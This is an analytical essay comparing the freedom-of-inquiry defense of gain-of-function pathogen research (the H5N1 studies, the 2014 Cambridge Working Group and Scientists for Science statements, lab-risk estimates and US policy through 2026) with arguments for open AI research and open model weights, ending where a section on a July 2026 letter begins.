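# The freedom-of-inquiry defense of gain-of-function research and of open AI research

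## Dangerous virus experiments and the 2014 call to limit them

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Much of it is harmless, but the term now mostly refers to experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect new hosts. Scientists have argued since 2011 over whether to limit such work when it could produce a potential pandemic pathogen, one that is likely to spread efficiently among people and cause serious disease, and to which few people are immune. One defense of the work appeals to freedom of inquiry, the claim that researchers should choose their questions and methods and publish their results without outside restriction. People who favor open AI research, including the signatories of a 2026 open letter, argue in similar terms for publishing findings and releasing model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an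 AI model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which lets the developer monitor and withdraw access. Both fields produce dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, and people in both argue about marginal risk, the risk that a publication or release adds to what people could already do without it. How far does a defense that works in one field apply to the other?

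Freedom of inquiry covers at least three liberties: to do an experiment, to publish its results, and to share a usable product of it, such as a virus sample or a file of model weights. Each carries different dangers. An experiment on a virus can go wrong in the laboratory before anything is published. A published result cannot itself infect anyone, but it can help a reader repeat the work, and its author cannot take it back. Someone who receives the product does not need to repeat the work. An argument for one of these liberties may therefore give little support to another.

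### The H5N1 studies

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but does not spread easily among them. About 60% of patients with a diagnosed infection have died, but Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, points out on his Virology Blog that the death rate among all infected people is hard to determine. Virologists disagreed about whether H5N1 could ever become transmissible in humans. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested whether it could spread between mammals. They used ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu.

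Experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Doherty and Thomas recalled in *Dangerous for ferrets* (2012) that Fouchier's announcement at a conference in Malta in 2011 was "big news", and word of Kawaoka's similar findings followed. Casadevall and Imperiale, in *Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2014), considered the major discovery to be that only a few changes were needed. This suggested that a human H5N1 pandemic might be possible if similar changes arose in nature.

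The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research, first recommended that the journals publish the two papers with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, officials called the board's members to Bethesda, Maryland, in early 2012 and gave them new drafts. Redaction was no longer practical, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication, and the board voted to publish both papers. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument for sharing the information compelling, but he remembered sitting exhausted in an empty part of the airport afterwards, wondering what would happen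 if something went wrong.

That vote dealt with the freedom to publish. The board's job was biosecurity, or preventing the deliberate misuse of research, and Casadevall and Imperiale write that concern shifted only later to biosafety, or preventing accidental escapes. Redacting a paper does not prevent an escape. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped the work for more than a year, then resumed it after federal officials promised more oversight. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, complained in GBH's *Biologists choose sides in safety debate over lab-made pathogens* (2014) that the pause had not advanced discussion of whether some experiments should not be done at all.

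### The Cambridge Working Group

Accidents in government laboratories drew attention to Relman's question in the summer of 2014. In June, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room at the NIH. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus.

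Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had been planning a meeting on the subject for weeks. On July 14 the Cambridge Working Group (2014) issued its consensus statement with 18 original signatories. CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* reported that most were laboratory scientists and epidemiologists. The list also included specialists in law and ethics. Four signatories, including Imperiale and Relman, had just finished their terms on the advisory board.

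The signatories of the two-paragraph statement asked for less than its critics sometimes supposed. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks, potential benefits and ways to reduce the risks. The assessment also had to compare the experiments with safer approaches, which the signatories preferred wherever possible. They suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar process, in which scientists in the 1970s proposed rules for recombinant DNA research. They did not ask for a permanent ban or any limit on publishing.

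The word "curtailed" was a compromise. Some people at the meeting wanted to call for a moratorium and others thought that too hostile to experiment, according to Undark. CIDRAP reported the result as a call to stop the work. But two signatories said in a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that neither had ever supported a moratorium. One of them, Imperiale, had also signed the rival statement from Scientists for Science, a group that preferred safe laboratories to limits on experiments. In practice, curtailing experiments until an assessment is complete seems to require some kind of pause, so signing the call is hard to reconcile with opposing a moratorium.

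The demand for a comparison with safer methods came from an argument that Lipsitch had published with Galvani two months earlier. Their paper, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), invoked the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of clinical research ethics. Under the Code, an experiment that endangers people is acceptable only if its expected benefits justify the risk and cannot be obtained by other methods. Lipsitch and Galvani thought the flu experiments failed on both counts. They argued that computer modeling, studies of single viral proteins, comparisons of natural strains and work on universal vaccines would teach more about flu at far less risk. On this view, defenders of a dangerous experiment have to show that it is more useful than other work the same money could fund, not just that it is useful.

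The most disputed sentence in the statement said that incidents with regulated pathogens had been "accelerating" and were happening on average "over twice a week" in US academic and government laboratories. Racaniello called the figure a misrepresentation on his podcast, according to a listener's notes beneath the Scientists for Science statement. His reasoning is clearer in an earlier post on the Virology Blog, where he relayed Fouchier's example that a high-security laboratory must record a computer crash as an incident, even though it releases no virus.

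He had a point. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 releases reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010, a little under two a week. Only 11 involved an infected worker, and none of those workers infected anyone else. The frequency was therefore roughly right, but a reader who took "incident" to mean "infection" would have overestimated the number of infections by a factor of nearly sixty. The objection does not affect the risk estimates that Lipsitch and his co-authors published, however, because those start from infections.

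### Estimating the risk

Biosafety levels grade laboratory containment from 1 to 4, and researchers have typically done the ferret experiments at level 3 or an enhanced version of it. Lipsitch and Galvani used a rate of two laboratory-acquired infections per 1,000 laboratory-years at level 3 in the United States, which they considered conservative. They applied it to a hypothetical, moderate research program of ten laboratories running for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years. The chance of no infection in that time is 0.998 to the 100th power, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%, which they reported as "nearly 20%".

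An infected worker might not start an epidemic. Lipsitch and Galvani cite an estimate of at least 10% for the chance that a flu infection from a laboratory would spread extensively, and simple models that give a chance between 5% and 60%. At 10%, the imaginary program has about a 2% chance of starting a major outbreak over its ten years. Using the models' range, that chance is between about 1% and 11%.

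Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, carried the calculation through to deaths. They had four infections at level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, again 0.2% a year. Multiplying by the 5% to 60% chance of spread gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby let the share of infected people who die range from 1% to 60%. They arrived at an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The article puts the deaths from a single pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure must be a slip, since the stated inputs give about 17 million.)

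An expected toll is an average over a great many years in which nothing happens and a very few catastrophic ones. The range is enormous mostly because nobody can know the death rate of a virus that does not exist yet. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their numbers might be too high, such as better containment in the laboratories concerned and the possibility that a virus spreading among ferrets would not spread among people. They also gave reasons why the numbers might be too low. For example, the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, which lowers the estimated rate for level 3.

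Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident reports and reached a much lower figure. He estimated that in his own laboratory, with ten workers, an infection that spread to others would occur far less than once every 33 billion years. Fouchier declared that he was active in the research and held a related patent, but he gives every step of his calculation, so anyone can check it. The table shows how each step lowers Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

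| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (none, entered as "less than one") | 4 | Accident reports |
| Count ten workers, not an average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 | Accident reports |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
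| Treated and vaccinated staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with reference to clinical studies |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

Together these steps reduce the risk by a factor of roughly 40 million. The first five make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. Klotz (2015) highlighted the 2,000-fold gap when he compared Fouchier's figure of one in a million per laboratory-year with two in a thousand.

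Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), disputed nearly every row. Finding no viral infections in a limited record does not show that the rate is below one divided by the years observed; the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by that number. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had been spent on viruses, the rate could be as high as about 0.15% a year, not much lower than the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace. They also called the factor of 10 for better containment arbitrary, though they agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for it. Vaccines and prompt treatment already protected many of the workers in the accident reports, so lowering the risk further to account for them counts their benefit twice. For reduced shedding, they thought a factor of 5 to 8 was more likely than 100.

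I think most readers will find their objection about unnoticed accidents the most damaging. Fouchier multiplies his safeguards as if each worked independently of the others, but quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone realizing that an exposure has occurred. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two together cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. They also do not help if the virus infects someone in a different building. In three CDC accidents in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless, so airtight cabinets in the first laboratory could not protect people in the second.

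Fouchier was right that an average for all level 3 laboratories is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But his figure describes only his own laboratory when it is run carefully, and he would have restarted the work only in places with comparable safeguards. The Cambridge group was asking about a whole line of research, wherever people might pursue it.

Fouchier also argued that ferret-adapted viruses would probably spread less well in people and that a 60% death rate was unrealistic. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that this was hard to reconcile with the original case for the experiments, which was that ferrets help predict which flu strains threaten humans. If the ferret results carry over poorly to people, the viruses are safer, but the results are also less useful for spotting the next pandemic. Fouchier replied that the experiments would still add to basic knowledge of how viruses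 travel through the air.

His last comparison was with nature, which has produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years, or roughly a 3% chance each year. That is well above anyone's estimate for a single laboratory. Imperiale told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a dozen laboratories would add about 1.2 percentage points to that annual risk, while at Fouchier's rate they would add a negligible amount.

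The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later produced a far more detailed assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. That range covers all such work in the country, so the risk per laboratory is mostly lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby had suggested. Even the lowest estimate, divided among ten laboratories, is tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure.

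## The Scientists for Science reply and the claim to free inquiry

In late July 2014, two weeks after the Cambridge statement, Paul Duprex of Boston University, Sean Whelan of Harvard and Vincent Racaniello replied by launching Scientists for Science with a short statement. They had been discussing how virologists should answer what Duprex called scare-mongering. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, they decided to explain why basic microbiology matters rather than stay quiet.

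The statement never mentions academic freedom or a right to do research. Its signatories came closest when they said that the best protection was to run high-containment facilities safely, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done". That is a claim about safety, which evidence could show to be wrong. A claimed right to inquire does not depend on such evidence in the same way.

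### The arguments in the statement

The signatories began by saying they were confident that research on dangerous pathogens can be done safely and is essential for understanding, preventing and treating disease. Few people in the Cambridge group would have disagreed, since such research includes most work on Ebola and tuberculosis, and the group had objected only to a small class of experiments. The broad opening therefore did not really answer them, and CIDRAP noted that the statement did not specifically mention gain-of-function studies.

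In December, Duprex, Fouchier, Imperiale and colleagues (2014) made a more specific defense in *Gain-of-function experiments*, a written debate with Lipsitch and Relman. Fouchier argued that other methods rarely prove that a particular genetic change causes a particular trait. Computer models find associations, and weakened strains do not always behave like wild ones. Relman accepted that the alternatives he favored might be slightly less informative, but he thought them much less risky.

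Fouchier also wrote that more than a century of work on dangerous pathogens had caused no major outbreak, even when laboratories took few precautions. Some people blame a laboratory accident for the 1977 flu epidemic. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened then, and that the epidemic is not evidence about the safety of laboratories that meet modern standards. But a record without major outbreaks is weak evidence against a rare risk, because at the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, a dozen laboratories could easily work for decades without starting a pandemic.

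The Scientists for Science signatories wrote that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because the results of such research "are often unanticipated and accrue over time". They did not call such analyses worthless, and Duprex later wrote that completely resisting them was not the answer.

The benefits of basic research are generally hard to foresee, but the harms can be too. The *Hamburg Declaration 2022* (2022) points out that the functions a virus gains in these experiments are often difficult to predict. If neither the benefits nor the harms are foreseeable, uncertainty alone is no reason to go ahead.

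There is a further problem, which is that safer research also has unforeseen benefits. Suppose a funder can spend the same money on a risky project or a safe one. Call their foreseeable benefits B₁ and B₂, their unforeseen benefits U₁ and U₂, and the expected harm of the risky project H. The risky project is the better choice only if

B₁ + U₁ − H > B₂ + U₂.

If both kinds of research are equally likely to produce useful surprises, U₁ and U₂ cancel out and the argument from unforeseen benefits makes no difference. Its defenders would have to show that dangerous experiments produce more of these surprises than other virology, by enough to outweigh H. They may be right, since the H5N1 studies surprised many virologists, but the signatories offered no evidence that dangerous experiments are more surprising in general.

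The argument is stronger against a permanent ban, which gives up benefits nobody has thought of yet, than against a pause, which delays them. The Cambridge group had asked for a pause until an assessment was done.

The signatories rejected the comparison with Asilomar because recombinant DNA research was largely unregulated in 1975, whereas pathogen research was extensively regulated by 2014. Federal regulations covered the most dangerous agents, funders sent proposals to peer reviewers, and safety committees examined each plan for reducing risk. The signatories were right about this oversight, but a committee that asks how to do an experiment safely may never ask whether anyone should do it. Lipsitch complained that researchers had begun gain-of-function experiments without making any quantitative case that the experiments' unique risks brought unique benefits.

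The rules also had gaps. NIH's main biosafety guidelines are nearly 50 years old and deal with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) generally assesses the risks of experiments and can refuse to fund them. But it also found that HHS does not always share key information about these reviews with the public, which means outsiders cannot check some of the oversight for themselves.

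One argument against limits on experiments is that safe facilities protect people better. Good ventilation and training reduce the danger from every pathogen in a building, so they may well prevent more infections per dollar than a rule affecting a handful of projects. However, a government can do both, and containment lowers the chance of an escape without reducing the number of deaths if one happens. Lipsitch thought a given accident rate might be acceptable when only laboratory workers are at risk but not when one infection could start a pandemic.

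Finally, the signatories wanted a neutral body to organize any further discussion, with outside experts assessing specific experiments in existing laboratories. Racaniello had proposed forming Scientists for Science on his podcast. According to a listener's notes beneath the group's statement, he feared that the Cambridge group would dominate a conference, though his co-host Dickson Despommier, who became a founding member, liked the idea of an Asilomar-style meeting. Both sides therefore wanted a meeting and some kind of risk assessment, but they disagreed about who should be in charge and whether the experiments should continue in the meantime.

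The signatories suggested the International Union of Microbiological Societies, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) or a national academy. A society of microbiologists may not be neutral in a dispute about restricting microbiologists, so a national academy seems a better choice. Even that might not have satisfied Relman, who thought it unethical to put the public at risk and then consult only scientists.

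### Who signed, and why

CIDRAP counted 36 founding signatories, although an early copy of the list has 37 names. The founding signatories included Fouchier, Kawaoka, and the Nobel laureates Peter Doherty and Harald zur Hausen. Thirteen more scientists added their names within two days. One was Ian Lipkin of Columbia, who had earlier joined a call for the European Commission to evaluate the risks and benefits of the same research. Imperiale, who signed both statements, was not a founding signatory. Like his frequent co-author Arturo Casadevall, he opposed a moratorium but wanted a better discussion of the risks.

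In *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) examined whether scientists chose sides because of their expertise or their social ties. They matched 378 signatories of the two statements with 19,257 of their publications, which showed who had collaborated with whom before the dispute. They sorted the papers into eight specialties with a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They then estimated how well a scientist's specialty and past collaborators predicted which statement the scientist signed, controlling for factors such as gender, country, number of publications and time since graduation.

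Virologists and immunologists were much more likely to support Scientists for Science, and cellular biochemists somewhat more likely. When Edelmann and colleagues accounted for both specialty and collaborators, these associations mostly held, while the influence of collaborators shrank. People who had worked on public health, evolutionary genetics or HIV drugs leaned towards the Cambridge statement, but their specialties predicted little once the model included collaborators. Having co-authors who had signed the statement remained a strong predictor.

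Edelmann and colleagues suggest that supporters relied on their knowledge of laboratory safety, while opponents were a looser coalition who recruited one another. This is plausible, but self-interest would explain the data equally well, since virologists know more about containment than epidemiologists do and also have more to lose if governments start restricting virology. Edelmann and colleagues note that most signatories had no direct interest in the disputed experiments, but Duprex himself thought the debate had implications for all of microbiology. The finding about collaborators is also ambiguous, because people may choose co-authors who already think as they do. The sample included only signatories, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about the many scientists who stayed out of the argument.

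### Freedom as a right and as a means

Other writers have defended a freedom to do research much more explicitly. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977) that the First Amendment to the US Constitution must protect research as well as speech, because scientists cannot publish findings they were never allowed to make. But he thought the state could regulate how researchers work to protect other people, as long as it did not suppress a line of inquiry because it disliked the knowledge that might result. On this account, a government could restrict experiments to prevent a pathogen from escaping, but it would find it harder to justify restricting them because of what readers might learn.

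In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (2012), John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin considered both prior restraint and conditions on funding in the case of the H5N1 papers. US courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders forbidding publication in advance, are unconstitutional. A government has much more freedom to decide what research it funds, since nobody has a right to a grant. This difference matters in practice because US limits on gain-of-function research have worked mainly through funding.

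Some of the virologists made a similar distinction. In *Gain-of-function experiments*, Duprex and Fouchier both wanted journals to publish experimental details by default. But Duprex, a founder of a group that opposed limits on types of experiment, conceded that the best time for any oversight was when scientists needed money and facilities to do the work.

In 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, under European Union rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. He applied under protest and got the licence, but the Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a district court found that neither exemption applied, partly because the study had a practical aim. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015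 without deciding whether the government had been right to demand a licence, since Fouchier already had one. The first ruling created a difficulty for defenders of the work, because emphasizing its value for pandemic preparedness made it seem less like the basic research that the rules exempt.

The European Society for Virology had complained to the European Commission about the licence requirement. Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reported that over 50 researchers then wrote to the Commission to ask it to evaluate the risks and benefits of such work. They disputed some of the benefits claimed for Fouchier's research and deliberately did not address export controls. Giorgio Palù, the society's president, thought they had missed the point. "We don't want to enter into the scientific quarrel," he said, according to a copy of the article.

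Palù's answer makes sense if freedom of inquiry is a right. A right to publish does not depend on whether the results are useful, and a government needs a very good reason to override it. But one can also value freedom of inquiry as a means to knowledge, because scientists who choose their own questions tend to discover more. The scientific dispute matters to this second defense, since the case for leaving a line of research alone is weaker if the research produces little knowledge or endangers many people. Scientists for Science argued this way. So did Imperiale in University of Michigan Health's *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research*, where he accepted oversight but warned against restricting scientists' ability to generate "the knowledge needed to protect ourselves from these pathogens".

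Critics have replied to both versions. Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson argued in 2015 that the ethical standards for research on human subjects should also apply to experiments that endanger the public. Scientists cannot enroll a patient in a dangerous trial just because they value free inquiry, and the people an escaped virus would infect have not volunteered. Relman wrote in *Gain-of-function experiments* that open sharing does not override the duty to prevent grave harm, though he thought restrictions on publishing need only be temporary. The *Hamburg Declaration 2022* affirmed the importance of scientific freedom but still asked governments to stop the experiments.

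In *The social contract for science and the value-free ideal* (2024), the philosophers Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch describe a mid-20th-century bargain that gave basic scientists public money and relieved them of responsibility for how society used their discoveries. They argue for a new bargain in which freedom comes with responsibility. Under it, researchers could not leave the consequences of their work to someone else, though the bargain does not by itself settle which experiments to allow.

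In *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, published in The New Atlantis, M. Anthony Mills argues that virologists treated a political question as a technical one. Fouchier came close to conceding this when he wrote that neither the risks nor the benefits are truly quantifiable, so weighing them "will remain a judgment call". If so, it is hard to see why virologists should make that judgment for everyone else. They can estimate how likely an escape is, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept.

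### The record of benefits

By the end of 2014, Duprex credited the flu experiments with early findings that would help manufacturers produce vaccines and health agencies monitor new strains. But Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, called the benefits "minimal if not zero" in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) and said the work had not changed vaccine design. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute, had argued that the experiments could not help much with vaccines or drugs, partly because nobody can predict flu outbreaks.

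Three years later, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had not yet materialized. Five years is a short time for basic science, and Scientists for Science had warned that benefits accrue slowly. But an appeal to future benefits can excuse any record. Defenders had also said the H5N1 results would be useful for public health in the near term, and the thin record counts against that claim.

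COVID-19 showed how much damage a new pathogen can do. That makes both preparation and avoiding accidents look more valuable, so it did not settle the debate. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought the pandemic had validated some arguments on each side and called others into question.

### US policy from 2014 to 2026

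In October 2014, less than three months after the Scientists for Science statement, the US government paused funding for experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. The statement's signatories had opposed such a pause. It applied to about 18 projects. Lipsitch called it long overdue. Duprex thought the wording was ambiguous, and Imperiale asked what "reasonably" meant and worried that the pause had no end date.

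In December 2017, HHS replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews of proposed experiments. Reviewers had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objected that this test was too narrow, because different experiments can promote the same values. A vaccine study might save as many lives as a transmission experiment without answering the same question, and reviewers who compare only methods for answering that question will overlook it.

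The government announced a broader policy in May 2024, and for a while the two sides were close to agreement. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, although he was disappointed that the public would not learn more about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, also welcomed the policy but warned that much would depend on how officials interpreted it.

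That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the government to replace it and to suspend or review funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

They were largely right. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so researchers do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous pandemic. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

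The replacement policy appeared on July 28, 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records that the White House approved it eight days earlier. The policy bars federal funding for seven categories of research, whereas the 2017 framework only required extra review. The categories include work that could make pathogens more transmissible or better able to evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens, and research on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in nature. The rules appear to cover every pathogen. A new independent board, which the government was to set up by October 26, will judge uncertain cases. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for five years.

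CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. It is unclear whether agencies kept to that date. Officials are also exploring ways to regulate privately funded research, which might need a new law. Robertson's constitutional argument would matter far more for that research, since the government could no longer say it was merely declining to pay.

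ASM, which Scientists for Science had once suggested as a neutral convener, had plainly taken a side by now. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should be "investing in facilities and training" rather than risk prohibiting useful research, which is almost exactly the argument of 2014. The official reply, ASM (2026), repeated another part of that argument by describing the many existing layers of oversight. It also made a newer complaint, that the policy combined broad definitions with severe penalties.

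The suspended tuberculosis projects lend that complaint some support. A rule that limits types of experiment has to define them, and a bad definition can stop harmless work while adding little safety. This problem supports the 2014 signatories' dislike of such limits better than anything they wrote at the time. A narrow limit may still be possible, since the Cambridge group had asked about a much smaller set of experiments than the government has now restricted.

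Lipsitch, who had moved to Stanford, was not satisfied either. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes his comment to *Science* that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall was harsher, and thought the government intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases. She also objected that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The 2014 signatories had used the same unpredictability to defend the research. But unpredictability is also a reason for oversight, because a study that looked safe when it was funded may turn into one that the policy forbids. The policy sends such studies to the new board, but Huxiu reports that both Lipsitch and Gronvall feared the uncertainty would deter work with almost no risk of causing disease.

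## The case for open AI research and open model weights

The virologists wanted governments to leave them free to do experiments and publish the results. AI researchers who argue for openness complain more often about companies. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have become more secretive about their models to protect a competitive advantage. These researchers need access to models and methods that companies own, and freedom from government interference does not provide it, because companies are also free to keep them secret.

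A developer can grant that access in parts. It can publish findings, such as its training methods or test results, without releasing the model, or release the weights and publish almost nothing about how it made them.

### What scientists can learn from open models

Michaelov and colleagues ask what a scientist can safely conclude from an experiment on a language model. One problem is that closed models change. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI no longer offers either version of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

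A closed model is also usually more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters or web search, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a good answer. Users also mostly see only the text of the answer, not the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the stuffing, even if it would have chosen neither word, and anyone with the weights can check.

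The table gives their conclusions about different kinds of study.

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, researchers can separate the model from the rest of the product | Yes |
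| Explain behavior from outputs | Only if, in addition, the developer reveals more than text | Yes |
| Explain behavior from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

This is a good argument for more access, but only partly an argument for releasing weights. Developers could solve several of the problems by keeping old versions available and reporting probabilities, though Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all of this. The problem in the last row is harder to solve, but even there a company could in principle let outsiders examine a model's internal workings on its own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already offers this kind of remote access to open models.

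Other research needs more than the weights. The nonprofit institute Ai2 also publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes research that depended on them. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. They could not have learned from the weights alone which questions the model had seen. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in medical uses, and whether models rely on information as recent as their stated cutoff dates. Another group searched the training text to investigate how models reason about drug names.

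All these studies needed a well-documented model, but it isn't clear that they needed a very powerful one. The scientific case is therefore strongest for models that could do little harm. It supports releasing the most capable models mainly when researchers want to study abilities that weaker models lack.

Many companies release a model's weights but withhold its training data, so users get the model's full capability while scientists get only part of what they need. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "open-washing" for releases that look transparent without allowing real scrutiny. They are mainly concerned that universities can no longer examine, reproduce or contest the systems on which research increasingly depends. Academics at poorer universities often rely on free versions of commercial products,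 which a company can restrict or withdraw at any time.

Of the defenders of openness, Chesterman and Loy come closest to the traditional idea of academic freedom, because they value universities as judges of knowledge that are independent of concentrated power. But open weights would solve only part of the problem that concerns them. By 2024 companies were producing 90% of notable AI models, largely because they could afford far more computing power, and a university that downloads a large model still has to pay to run it. So Chesterman and Loy put some of their hope in public computing facilities. They also think universities should concentrate on judging and documenting research instead of competing at the frontier.

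### The dispute over SB 1047

Academics had already opposed California's SB 1047 on similar grounds. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In August 2024, researchers at seven University of California campuses signed a statement against it, along with postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, they feared that it would harm research by discouraging companies from releasing open models. They also called AI risk forecasting unscientific. This objection resembles the virologists' complaint that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right, and it has a similar weakness, because a risk that nobody can forecast may still be large.

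Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that restrictions on open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She worried that people would hesitate to build on a program if someone might later shut it down. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a shutdown requirement only for models that companies directly control, which seems to exclude downloaded copies. Researchers could still lose access to open models, because a company that fears penalties for other people's misuse may not release weights at all.

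Mozilla (2024) also argued that open models make research more accessible and easier to check, though it praised the bill's plan for a public computing resource. Other academics wanted the bill to pass. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, as the researchers wanted, but largely for other reasons. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he credited the state's lead in AI partly to its research and education institutions. His main objection was that the bill covered only large, expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and might give the public a false sense of security.

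### The July 2026 letter

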